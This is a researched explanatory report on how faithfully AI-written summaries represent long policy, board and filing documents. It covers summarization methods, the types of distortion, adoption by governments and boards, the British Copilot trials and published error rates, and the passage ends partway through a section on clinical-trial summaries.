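# Faithfulness of AI summaries used by policymakers and executives

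## What a faithful summary is and where decision-makers use AI summaries

An AI summary is a short text that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes to stand in for a longer one. Officials, ministers, company directors and investors receive documents hundreds of pages long, such as impact assessments, risk registers, consultation responses, board packs and annual filings. Assistants and analysts have long condensed these for them. Chatbots and office software now do some of that work in seconds, and a reader short of time may never open the original. A summary is faithful if it conveys what the source document says, with the same scope, certainty and balance. Its faithfulness depends partly on how the software fed the document to the model.

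### How a language model summarizes a long document

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, the window held 128,000 tokens, or roughly 200 pages, according to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* as of June 2026.

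A model can summarize a document in one pass if it fits in the context window, but it may still use some parts of the text better than others. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) studied summaries from six datasets, written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and several other models. The summaries were more faithful to the beginning and end of the input than to the middle, and faithfulness fell when the researchers moved the most important material to the middle. These models are far behind those of late 2026, so the study suggests where losses might occur but is a poor guide to how large they are now. Losses in the middle matter because a policy report tends to open with its findings and close with its recommendations, with the assumptions and the limits of the data in between.

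Documents too long to summarize in one pass are often handled by hierarchical merging, in which the software splits the text into chunks, and the model summarizes each chunk and then merges the summaries until only one remains. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, describe this as a common technique for texts above 100,000 tokens and warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations, meaning content with no basis in the source. This can happen because each merge uses only the earlier summaries, so the model cannot restore a caveat dropped in the first round or check an error against the document. A variant, incremental updating, keeps one running summary and revises and compresses it after every chunk, so a point from the opening pages can be lost at any later compression. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) gives 2,048 tokens as an example of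 chunk size.

Wan and colleagues tried both piecewise methods to stop models from neglecting the middle of the source, and found that they hurt faithfulness. The methods are still used even though context windows have grown, and *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) cites the same neglect as a limitation of using a longer window instead. Ou and Lapata had more success by adding passages from the original at the merging stage, which outperformed plain merging with Llama 3.1 models on legal and narrative texts. *SPD-RAG* (2026), a system with a separate agent for each document, uses the same method.

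With retrieval, the software instead stores the document as a searchable set of passages and gives the model only those that best match a search phrase, so the model never sees what the search misses. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) measures the loss using multiple-choice questions about articles of typically 5,000 to 7,000 tokens. With plain retrieval, the model answered 70.4% correctly, about nine points lower than with the full article. Retrieval that followed the document's structure reached 81.0% using roughly a quarter of the words, a score not statistically different from that with the full text. On 60 novels, the structured method did no better than plain retrieval (55.7% against 56.8%).

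These tests measure question answering, and a question specifies what to search for in a way that a request for a summary does not. A search for "main risks" may well miss a paragraph, forty pages later, disclosing that the risk model rests on two years of data. Microsoft's *How reference and document lengths affect Copilot responses* states that its assistant Copilot needs all of a long document as context to summarize it.

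Commercial products mix these methods, and the person who uploads a file may not know which one produced the summary. OpenAI says that when a single document exceeds 110,000 tokens, ChatGPT Enterprise puts the first 110,000 in the model's context window and the rest in a search index. With several documents, it divides 55,000 tokens evenly among them, then divides another 55,000 in proportion to what remains of each. The GPT-series models run one search per prompt, and the "o-series" reasoning models run two or three. By OpenAI's conversion of tokens to pages, more than half of a 400-page report would reach the model only if a search retrieved it.

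OpenAI acknowledges that the approach can struggle with summaries of very large documents. It advises users to break them into parts, and they can then ask for a "summary of summaries", which is hierarchical merging done by hand. Microsoft also suggests summarizing in chunks. Its Copilot in Word takes the whole document into account, but Microsoft's *Create a summary of your document with Copilot in Word* says it does not always provide citations to later content. A reader who checks a summary by following its citations may therefore find fewer to check for the later parts of a report.

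### Faithfulness, factuality and the ways a summary fails

A summary is faithful if it accurately represents its source document, and factual if its statements are true of the world, whatever the source says. Suppose a ministry wrongly forecasts growth of 3%. A summary that repeats the 3% is faithful but not factual. If the model substitutes the correct figure without saying so, the summary is factual but unfaithful, and it misleads the reader about what the ministry forecast.

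Much of the research literature uses a narrower idea of faithfulness. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats a summary as unfaithful when it contains information neither grounded in nor aligned with the source. By that standard, a summary could leave out the one paragraph that mattered and still pass. That is not enough for someone who will base a decision on the summary, so scope, certainty and balance also belong in the definition.

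Five kinds of distortion are common in AI summaries. An unsupported claim, which researchers call an extrinsic error, is one that the source neither states nor implies. A contradiction, or intrinsic error, conflicts with the source. Omission means leaving out something the reader needed to understand or decide correctly, since every summary leaves things out and most cuts are harmless. Overgeneralization is stating a finding more broadly than the source does, for example by leaving out which group it applied to. Certainty distortion is a change in how confidently a claim is expressed, often because the model drops a hedge, a word such as "may" or "suggests" that signals uncertainty.

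The following risk paragraph is invented. Its four sentences hold a probability, a condition, a caveat and a dissent.

> The project team estimates about a 15% chance that the Northgate payments system will fail for more than a day next year. That estimate assumes that a backup data centre is working by March. It is based on only two years of incident records and may be too low. The chief engineer disagrees and thinks such a failure is more likely than not.

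A faithful summary, also invented, could read: "The team sees about a 15% chance that the Northgate payments system will fail for over a day next year, if a backup data centre is working by March. The estimate is based on only two years of records and may be too low. The chief engineer thinks a failure is more likely than not." Each row below shows that summary with one change.

| Distortion | The change (invented) | Effect on the reader |
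|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | Adds "A failure would cost about £40 million." | Weighs the risk against a cost that nobody estimated |
| Contradiction | "may be too low" becomes "may be too high" | Relaxes where the source gives reason to worry |
| Omission | Drops "if a backup data centre is working by March" | Takes the 15% to hold even if the data centre is late |
| Overgeneralization | "the Northgate payments system" becomes "the department's payments systems" | Applies one system's estimate to all of them |
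| Certainty distortion | "may be too low" becomes "is too low" | Treats a possible error as an established one |

The categories overlap at the edges: a model that deletes "may" has, strictly, omitted a word. Certainty still deserves separate treatment, and Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give it a formal definition. Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference for one rewritten text is then

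δ = c(rewritten text) − c(original text).

A positive δ means that the rewriting made the claim sound surer, and a negative δ that it made the claim sound more doubtful. Their certainty distortion rate is the share of texts in a collection for which δ is not zero. They distinguish this from factuality and from calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In one of their examples, a radiology report gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 (8B), a small open model, paraphrased the report and attributed the space to the disease outright. If the patient did have the disease, the paraphrase would be factually correct but would still misreport what the radiologist was prepared to conclude.

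The hardest case for a checker contains no false sentence at all. Here is another invented summary of the Northgate paragraph:

> The team estimates about a 15% chance that the Northgate payments system will fail for more than a day next year. It drew on two years of incident records and took a backup data centre into account. The chief engineer has also assessed the risk.

Every line of this summary has support in the source, but the summary as a whole misleads through omission and poor balance. It presents the condition as a precaution and the thin data as evidence, and the chief engineer appears to have endorsed a figure that the engineer in fact rejects. A minister could approve the project on this summary and be astonished by the original. A checker would find the failure only by asking what a reader would believe after reading the whole summary.

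*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes invented citations in AI-written government reports. These are a different failure from an unfaithful summary, because the model is helping to write a document rather than condensing an existing one.

### Where decision-makers read AI summaries

Public evidence on ministerial briefings shows much more about which AI tools government offices have than about what ministers read. In *Government Departments* (DSIT, 2025), a written parliamentary answer, the minister Feryal Clark confirmed that the chatbot Redbox was available in Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), the Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's Office. The trade department, DBT, ran its own version, which let staff upload documents for analysis and summary. In the same month, an MP asked whether officials used AI tools to write submissions to the Prime Minister,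 and the minister who replied only referred to an earlier answer (Cabinet Office, 2025).

Redbox reached more than 6,000 users before its developers closed it in 2025. By then, Copilot and Google's Gemini had become widely available in government. *Building better government*, the British government's catalogue of its own AI tools, lists more specialized ones. Parlex searches and analyses the parliamentary record, partly to prepare ministers. The Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street received it in November 2025, and it has over 700 active users. Scout, still in testing, summarizes the hundreds of documents behind reviews of major public projects and flags possible risks for the expert reviewers. According to *From Redbox to Assist* (2026), the trade department (DBT) has since added a checker for submissions, the papers that officials send up to ministers.

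Other governments are also adopting AI tools. Cassidy (2026), in *Progress on DPMC's AI Adoption*, a memo to New Zealand's prime minister, reported that the basic version of Copilot was on every desktop in the prime minister's department. The Australian Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026) budgets A$166.4 million over three years to expand a government AI platform and to build and pilot a secure assistant. The plan keeps human decision-makers accountable for decisions, but this doesn't determine what they will have read before making them.

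However, neither Britain's AI minister nor its Technology Secretary had used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, according to a freedom-of-information response reported in Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). Irish departments said that staff may use certain AI tools but may not generate answers with them for members of parliament or the media, according to Hosford's *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (2026). Neither report rules out ministers reading briefings that officials prepared with a model's help, which seems more likely than direct use and is harder to trace. Thomas's *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (2026) reported in November that the British defence ministry does not centrally track such use and leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information.

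Surveys of officials suggest wide but fairly shallow use. Britain's Civil Service People Survey included questions about AI for the first time in autumn 2025, and 27% of staff reported that it saved them at least an hour a week, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*. Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* describes a survey of more than 2,000 civil service managers by the FDA, a trade union. Nearly two in three had used AI personally, but nine in ten of those described only basic administrative tasks. Neither survey measures the use of AI to summarize policy documents separately, so the share of officials who rely on such summaries is unknown.

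Public consultations are the clearest example of summarising large volumes of text. British central government receives around 23 million answers to consultation questions a year, and reading them by hand takes about 75,000 working days. Its tool Consult sorts the answers into themes, which analysts then study. By mid-2026 the developers had tried it on 26 live consultations and published evaluations of three. In *Building better government*, they judge that their own tool consistently matched human performance.

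In casework, each summary can affect an individual. AI tools in the British probation service have summarized over 150,000 meetings, according to *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (GDS, 2026), a blog post from the government's digital service. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the official who decides an asylum claim now reads an AI summary of the interview.

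The survey evidence is better for company boards than for ministries. For *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, Lang, Lien and Timmermans (2026) collected 777 usable responses from Norwegian board members in January and February 2026. About 73% of those who answered the question had at least experimented with AI in their board work, and 40% of these users, or a little under 30% of everyone who answered, had it pre-read or summarize board materials. Most users relied on publicly available tools such as ChatGPT, and 57% of respondents had no formal guidelines. The respondents chose to take part, many through a board-software company that co-produced the study, and the researchers treat their adoption figures as an upper bound.

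Vendors' surveys appear to show more use, partly because they count differently. Diligent, which sells board software, surveyed 104 directors of American public companies in 2026 and found that 82% had used generative AI in board work in the previous six months. Roughly 30% of all the directors surveyed had used it to summarize board books or meeting materials, which is around 37% of users and close to the Norwegian result. Fortune's *Most boards have no AI policy* reports a vendor-sponsored figure of 54% of AI-using directors, well above both. *How boards are using AI today*, by Cooper and Morrison (2026) for the consultancy Deloitte, drew on responses from 92 public and 14 private companies. Most respondents were unsure whether their directors used such tools at all.

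Few directors endorse reading the summary alone. IoD Ireland, a professional institute for directors, polled 378 Irish directors and business leaders in February and March 2026. In that poll, 76% said AI summaries of board papers should only supplement their own reading, and just 6% said the summaries could serve as a primary tool. *AI use by directors and boards*, from the Australian directors' institute AICD, goes further and lists relying on a summary of unread board papers as a red flag. These are statements about good practice, though, and directors with long board papers and little time may not follow it.

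The evidence is thinnest for company filings. In the study by Lang and colleagues, about 24% of AI users used it to analyse financial reports, and the British trade department has built InvestLens, a tool for company intelligence. The filings themselves may be partly written by AI. In a survey of more than 600 governance professionals, reported in the Chartered Governance Institute UK and Ireland's *New research*, 74% were concerned about the accuracy of AI-generated content in corporate reporting. None of these surveys asked investors how often they read a summary instead of the filing.

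## Three views on relying on AI summaries

People who use AI summaries, or are responsible for staff who do, disagree about how far a decision-maker can rely on them. Some think the summaries are already good enough to act on. Others would keep them out of any decision with serious consequences. The most common view is that a summary is a guide to the source document, which somebody still has to open. Error rates alone will not settle this, because two people could agree on how often a model drops a caveat and still disagree about relying on it if only one of them expects the reader to check the source.

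### The case for acting on the summary

Few people say outright that a minister or director should act on a document nobody has read. IoD Ireland's poll found very little support for doing so with board papers. The British government's public case for AI assistants is that they save time. A June 2025 ministerial statement (UK Parliament, 2025) called the civil service trial of Copilot "a landmark government AI experiment". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the trial highlighted significant productivity gains, according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*. Neither the statement nor Kyle recommended leaving documents unread. But governments that buy this software on a large scale presumably expect staff to use its output, and there is a serious argument for letting them.

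One argument for relying on AI summaries is that if nobody has time to read every answer to a public consultation, the alternative to an imperfect summary is a small sample or nothing. This is persuasive for consultations, where one misfiled answer among thousands will rarely change the result. It is much less persuasive for a submission asking a minister to approve a single project, because somebody can read that document, and the decision may depend on one condition that the summary leaves out.

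The realistic alternative to an AI summary is often an unread document. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) offers some support for this. Staff kept diaries of each task they used Copilot for, and when they summarized research, they estimated an average saving of 1.4 hours, after a deduction for output they never used. That fell to 0.8 hours once the evaluators also deducted the time spent on tasks that people took on only because they had Copilot. Some of the summarizing was therefore extra work, which reduced the measured time saving, but some of those summaries may have covered documents that would otherwise have gone unread.

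However, the comparison with an unread document leaves out other options. Many policy reports open with a summary by their own authors, and an official can often ask a colleague who knows the subject. The comparison also assumes that a poor summary is better than none. People who have not read a report usually know they haven't, and may ask questions or put off the decision. After reading a fluent summary, they may feel no need to do either.

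Defenders of AI summaries also point out that people distort documents. An official condensing a report for a minister may be tired, misunderstand the statistics or have a departmental position to protect. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects AI summaries to be perfect, but it does not show that they are as good as human ones. In an Australian regulator's trial, which used a model that is now long out of date, the human summaries were rated higher. Mistakes in a human summary can also be easier to catch, because a minister can ask the official who wrote a briefing why it leaves out the chief engineer's objection, and the official can remember the reason. A model asked the same question will write a plausible answer, but it may not be the real reason for the omission.

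Finally, models keep improving, so evidence from 2024 may badly understate how well the tools of late 2026 perform. This is probably the best reason to distrust old error rates, but the argument holds only if the improvement extends to the qualities a decision-maker needs. A model could stop inventing facts and still leave out dissent or turn "may" into "is", so each kind of distortion needs its own evidence.

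### What the British trials measured

The trial that ministers publicized gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in twelve government organizations between 30 September and 31 December 2024. They saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The figure comes from a survey that 7,115 users answered towards the end of the trial. Each chose a range for the time they saved daily, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts took the midpoint of each range except the highest, which they treated as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving. The trial had no comparison group, and the Government Digital Service could not establish how people spent the time they saved.

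Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the parliamentary committee that scrutinizes public spending, called the number "curiously specific" in a March 2026 letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026). He also asked in the letter whether the benefits would outweigh the cost of licences, training and security. He has also argued that buying AI platforms will not by itself make civil servants more productive, according to City AM's *MPs urge Whitehall to prioritise AI training as digital gap widens*.

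There is good reason to be wary of people's own estimates of how much time they save. Microsoft (2024), which sells Copilot, ran a laboratory study of 147 freelance workers and found that people using Copilot thought it had saved them 36 minutes, when the measured saving was 12. They still finished their tasks 29% faster, with no statistically significant change in accuracy. Civil servants may not overestimate their savings threefold, but we can't tell from a survey alone.

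Later evaluations by individual departments are sometimes wrongly cited as showing no gain. The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licences for the last three months of 2024 and analysed 300 diaries. Its evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and the colleagues without licences whom they interviewed had noticed no improvement. But productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and they collected little data on it, so the result leaves open whether productivity rose.

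*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 22. The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 similar staff who did not have Copilot, and asked both groups how long they spent on eight routine tasks. Without controls for interest in and experience of AI, the estimated saving was 10 to 12 minutes. The evaluators' explanation is that people keen on AI may spend longer on such tasks to begin with, which hides part of the benefit. That is possible, but nearly half of the 19-minute estimate depends on those controls.

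The 19 minutes is also an average over the eight tasks, not their total. The separate estimates range from 9 minutes for summarizing or transcribing meetings to 26 for searching for information, with 24 for summarizing information or research. Together they add up to more than two and a half hours a day, but only 30% of users said Copilot saved them more than an hour. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and nobody measured their work before the trial. The study is more informative than a survey of users alone, but it is hard to derive a firm estimate of time saved from it.

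HMRC, the tax authority, allocated 3,000 Copilot licences at random, which avoids the bias of enthusiasts volunteering. Participants reported saving about 60 minutes a week, adjusted for uneven use and for who answered the survey, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. That is roughly 12 minutes a day, less than half the figure from the cross-government trial, and it is still self-reported. By April 2026 HMRC was rolling out 29,000 licences (Horton, 2026, *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*).

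The largest claim comes from NHS England, which is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial that reported savings of 43 minutes a day, according to Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*. The number came from just 86 self-selected case studies, according to Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*, which draws on a freedom-of-information request reported in Private Eye. The same document apparently also gave a figure of four hours a month, or about 12 minutes per working day.

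Outside government, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment with more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, reported in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*. Those who used Copilot spent half an hour less each week reading email and completed documents 12% faster. The researchers all worked for Microsoft, but random assignment makes this better evidence than most of the British surveys. Together, the studies make a modest time saving likely, but the larger headline figures are doubtful.

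These time savings do not show whether the summaries were faithful. A summary that dropped every caveat would save at least as much time as one that kept them. The Department for Business and Trade tested accuracy directly by watching people work and having an analyst mark the results without knowing who had used Copilot. People with Copilot took 12 minutes 37 seconds on average to summarize reports and scored 4 out of 5 for accuracy, while people without it took 41 minutes 34 seconds and scored 2.5. This is encouraging for those who would act on AI summaries, but the whole test involved six people with Copilot and five without, spread over four kinds of task. The Copilot users were less accurate on spreadsheets and slides. The test also scored what people produced with Copilot, not what Copilot produces for someone who never opens the report.

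### The case for keeping summaries out of consequential decisions

Staff who work closely with texts were among the least satisfied users in these trials. Legal and policy staff at the Department for Business and Trade found Copilot less suitable for their work than other staff did. One said that with legal text "it's important that every word is right", and another said that only a person could combine all the relevant considerations. In the cross-government trial, policy teams struggled when their sources contained several contrasting opinions. These staff were describing their own jobs, not proposing a general rule, but their complaints lead to a principled objection.

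The objection is that choosing what to keep requires judgement, because whether a caveat matters depends on the decision at hand. In the invented Northgate example, the condition about the backup data centre is a detail to someone compiling a list of government computer systems, but it is the most important clause in the paragraph to a minister deciding whether to delay that data centre. Whoever writes the summary therefore makes part of the decision, and the minister is accountable for that part without having seen it made.

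This argument assumes that the model does not know what the decision is. That is often true, because people tend to ask only for a summary, but a user can explain what the minister has to decide and ask for every condition that bears on it. The question is then how well models follow such instructions. The argument also applies to human assistants, who have always filtered what ministers see. Defenders of a special rule for AI have to show that a model selects worse than an experienced official or that its choices are harder to question.

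They also argue that a reader cannot see what a summary has left out, whereas an invented number may look strange enough to check. The British trials provide little evidence on this. The Department for Business and Trade asked users whether they had met "false or misleading information presented as fact", and 22% said yes and 43% said no. A user whose summary had omitted a dissenting opinion could honestly have answered no.

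The Department for Work and Pensions found that 85% of users rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good. Its interviews suggest that users were often confident because they knew the material and could check what Copilot had written. They were warier when the content was complex or unfamiliar. Someone who attended a meeting is well placed to notice an omission from the notes, but a minister reading a summary of a 300-page impact assessment they have never seen is not. Users' satisfaction with meeting notes is therefore weak evidence that the minister can rely on the summary. This argument assumes that nobody who knows the document checks the summary for the minister, though in many offices somebody could.

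Another concern is that a model's bias will repeat in every office that uses it. This could matter even if the model is no worse than a person. Suppose ten offices summarize the same report, and each has a 10% chance of omitting a particular caveat. If ten analysts work independently, the chance that all of them omit it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the offices share a model that always treats the report the same way, the chance is one in ten. Each office is equally likely to omit the caveat in either case, but with the shared model there may be no colleague elsewhere in government who noticed it and can point it out.

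Real offices fall between these extremes. Analysts trained in the same department share habits, so their mistakes are not independent. Departments use different AI products, and a model's output varies with the prompt and the software around it. One advantage of a shared flaw is that a researcher who finds it can warn everyone at once, whereas the quirks of a thousand analysts are practically impossible to catalogue. The concern is strongest if models consistently err in one direction, such as sounding more certain than the source, and nobody is measuring it.

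The last argument concerns the people a decision affects. An asylum seeker can dispute a mistake in an interview record, but not one in a summary they never see. The Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organization, has objected to the use of AI summaries in asylum cases. I don't think this argument supports a general ban, since showing people the summary would also meet the objection. But the objection is strong when nobody discloses the summary, because the person who knows the facts best and has the most reason to correct mistakes cannot do so. It is weaker for summaries of risk registers or annual filings, which don't concern any one person in the same way.

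A rule against AI summaries would also be hard to apply. Someone would have to judge which decisions are consequential, and a minister may not know that an official used an AI summary to write a briefing.

### The case for using the summary as a guide

Most people who have expressed an opinion prefer to use the summary alongside the document, including a large majority in the IoD Ireland poll. Most Copilot users the Department for Work and Pensions interviewed felt responsible for the final product and saw the tool as a support for their own judgement. The Government Digital Service concluded that human oversight was always necessary.

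On this view, a summary serves as a better table of contents. A director can use it to find which of twelve board papers contains the difficult decision, an official can use it to recall what an earlier report covered, and a newcomer can get enough background to follow the original. Mistakes do less harm because readers see the original before deciding anything. The approach also keeps much of the benefit that attracts people to AI summaries, and it suits a technology whose error rates change every few months.

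This view depends on readers going back to the document, which uses up the time that the summary was supposed to save. A few users told the Department for Work and Pensions that checking Copilot's output could cancel out the time saved, and one thought it would have been better to do the work by hand from the start. In diaries from the Department for Business and Trade, people reported spending less time on quality assurance in 48% of the cases where Copilot transcribed or summarized a meeting. The diaries don't show whether this was because the notes needed less correction or because people checked them less carefully.

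Going back to the source is also harder if the software does not show where a statement came from. When the Government Digital Service's participants pointed Copilot's agents at a folder of documents, the agents struggled to identify which ones they had used. A reader who follows a summary's references will check the claims it contains, but has no particular reason to turn to page 140, which sets out the assumption the summary omitted.

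Using summaries to decide what to read raises a further difficulty. Suppose a director reads twelve summaries and opens the three papers that look important. The director decides to skip the other nine based on their summaries alone. If one of those summaries makes a serious risk sound routine, the director may skip the paper that most needed reading. People who use summaries this way rely on them to convey accurately how important each paper is, even if they would never rely on them for a number.

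This position is sound advice, but it protects busy people only if they follow it. A director who reads the summary and then the whole paper loses little, but one who plans to read the paper and runs out of time ends up acting on the summary, whatever the board's policy is.

### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement comes down to facts that researchers can investigate:

- How often do summaries of long documents contain errors? If serious ones are rare in current models, the case for acting on summaries becomes much stronger. A benchmark from the research organization RAND bears on this question.
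- Do models preserve certainty and scope, or do they make findings sound firmer and broader? Random slips would partly cancel out across many documents. A consistent lean would not, and it would support the worry about many offices sharing one model.
- When a caveat disappears, does the decision change? Leaving out most details is harmless, and the objection to AI summaries rests on the minority of cases where it is not.
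- What happens to disagreement? Policy teams in the British trial had trouble with contrasting opinions, but their complaint concerns the Copilot of late 2024.
- Can software detect these distortions? A reliable automatic check would make it safer to act on a summary without opening the document, provided that it catches omissions as well as false statements.
- How do AI summaries compare with those that officials and analysts write under ordinary time pressure? Both defenders and opponents appeal to this comparison, often without evidence.
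- Do readers return to the source document? If they rarely do, advice to treat the summary as a guide will in practice permit people to act on it alone.

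## How often summaries of long documents contain errors

Published error rates for AI summaries range from below 1% to above 40%. The rates depend on the model, the length of the source documents, and whether the researchers counted faulty summaries or faulty sentences. Most of the figures cover unsupported claims and contradictions, because a checker can look for those one sentence at a time. Many studies don't measure omissions, which are harder to count.

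### The Vectara leaderboard

Some of the best-known figures come from Vectara, a company that sells tools for building AI assistants on a client's own documents. Its leaderboard ranks models by how often they hallucinate when summarizing. Every model receives the same articles and is told to use only the information in the passage, infer nothing and stay under a fifth of the original length. Vectara's detector, a separate model, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that score below 0.5. Articles that a model declines to summarize don't count toward its rate, so Vectara also publishes how often each model answered. The rates depend on the detector's accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara's own researchers, proposes another method because of the limitations of such detectors.

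Until late 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* tested models on 1,000 short texts. In the August 2025 edition, the best models had hallucination rates of 0.6% to 1.1%. The top models' scores were by then so close that the test could barely distinguish them, and Vectara replaced the texts with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, finance, politics and medicine. About half are complex texts, such as a technical manual for an electronic device.

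The rates were much higher on the new set. The lowest at launch was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%, and Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%. The rates rose because Vectara had made the test harder, not because the models had got worse. Within the new set, rates were consistently higher for complex articles and generally higher for long ones.

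These results describe the leading models of late 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The leaderboard gives little reason to expect the newer models to make fewer errors. Gemini 3 Pro was far more capable than Flash-Lite but had about four times its hallucination rate. Several of the other models above 10% were also built to reason at length before answering. Such models may add conclusions of their own, which the instruction forbids, but the rates alone cannot confirm this.

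The 13.6% rate is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a summary of a ministry's impact assessment contains an error. The longest articles in the set come to about 50 pages by OpenAI's conversion, so a summary of a 300-page document could well contain more errors. On the other hand, the rate doesn't measure how serious the errors are. Adding a minister's first name that the article never gave may count against a model as much as inventing a cost estimate. Omissions don't count, so the misleading Northgate summary would presumably pass.

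Some of the same models did much worse on the grounding section of Google's FACTS benchmark, which tests whether an answer sticks to a document supplied with the question. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, GPT-5 69.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Gemini 3 Pro thus fell 31 points short of a perfect score, compared with a failure rate of 13.6% at Vectara. Both figures can be right because the two tests set different tasks and use different judges.

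### From faulty claims to faulty summaries

Vectara counts summaries. Many studies count claims or sentences instead, and their rates look much lower for work of the same quality. Suppose that each claim in a summary has a probability p of being wrong, that the summary makes n claims, and that errors occur independently. Then

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model gets 99% of its claims right and its errors are independent, about a third of its 40-claim summaries would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%).

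| Share of claims that are wrong | Summaries with an error, 10 claims each | 40 claims each | 100 claims each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 99% |

Errors in real summaries are unlikely to be fully independent, since a model that misreads one table may get five claims wrong. If 100 summaries of 40 claims each contain 40 wrong claims in total, the share of summaries with an error can range from 1%, if all the wrong claims are in one summary, to 40%, if no two are in the same summary. Assuming independence gives 33%, which is near the top of that range and probably somewhat too high for a model whose errors cluster.

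The expected number of errors does not depend on whether the errors are clustered. A director who reads twelve board paper summaries, with 40 claims in each summary, reads 480 claims. At an error rate of 1%, the director can expect about five of them to be wrong.

Only some of those errors would matter. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) cites a study of clinical summaries by Asgari and colleagues (2025), in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of them and classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. If errors were independent, a summary of 20 such sentences would have a 26% chance of containing a hallucination and a 12% chance of containing a major one. The chance of a major hallucination is more useful to a decision-maker, but few studies report a similar figure.

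### Which errors are most common

*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 16 novels. The novels averaged about 100,000 tokens, the length of a large policy report, and most were published after the models' training had ended. The researchers split each novel into passages of about 4,000 tokens and had GPT-4o write questions about each passage. Each model then received the whole book and wrote a short summary in answer to each question. The main test covered six models from 2024: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

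GPT-4o also served as the model judge, labeling each sentence as faithful or not. It labeled only 58% of sentences faithful in answers to analytical questions and 55% in answers about the plot. Of the errors, 95% were unsupported claims and 5% were contradictions, so contradictions made up roughly 2% of all sentences. Nearly all the contradictions got a name, a number or a relationship wrong, and hardly any reversed the meaning of a whole sentence.

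The overall error rate is probably too high. To save money and improve accuracy, the judge saw only the passage behind the question, not the whole book. GPT-4o was right 92% of the time when it checked sentences against the passage alone, but only 53% of the time, close to chance, when it used the full text. A model that had read the whole novel could add a correct detail from another chapter, and a judge that saw only about six pages could mark that detail as unsupported. This would inflate both the error rate and the share of errors that are unsupported claims. Unsupported claims are therefore probably the more common error, but the 95% figure may overstate by how much.

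In the same experiment, Deng and colleagues measured omission by sorting the facts in each passage into main themes, supporting points and fine details. For analytical questions, the summaries included between 76% and 90% of the themes, depending on the model and the passage's position in the book, but only between 11% and 27% of the details. A vague request does not explain these omissions, because the models had received a question about that passage. They omitted details from the middle of the book most often, which is consistent with Wan and colleagues' findings. In a policy document, the condition attached to an estimate could easily count as a detail.

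Deng and colleagues also compared two 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, one of them trained in step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning version's share of faithful sentences was 13 percentage points higher, but its share of relevant facts included was 7 points lower. The reasoning models on Vectara's leaderboard had high error rates, so the effect of such training seems to vary with the model and the task. A summary can also become more faithful, in the narrow sense used in these tests, by including less information.

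Unsupported claims were also the main problem in summaries of much shorter texts. Williams gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the registry records of 200 completed clinical trials. Each model summarized every trial three times, once for doctors, once for patients and once for the insurers and other bodies that pay for treatment. The instructions told the models to use only information from the record and to acknowledge missing data rather than fill it in.

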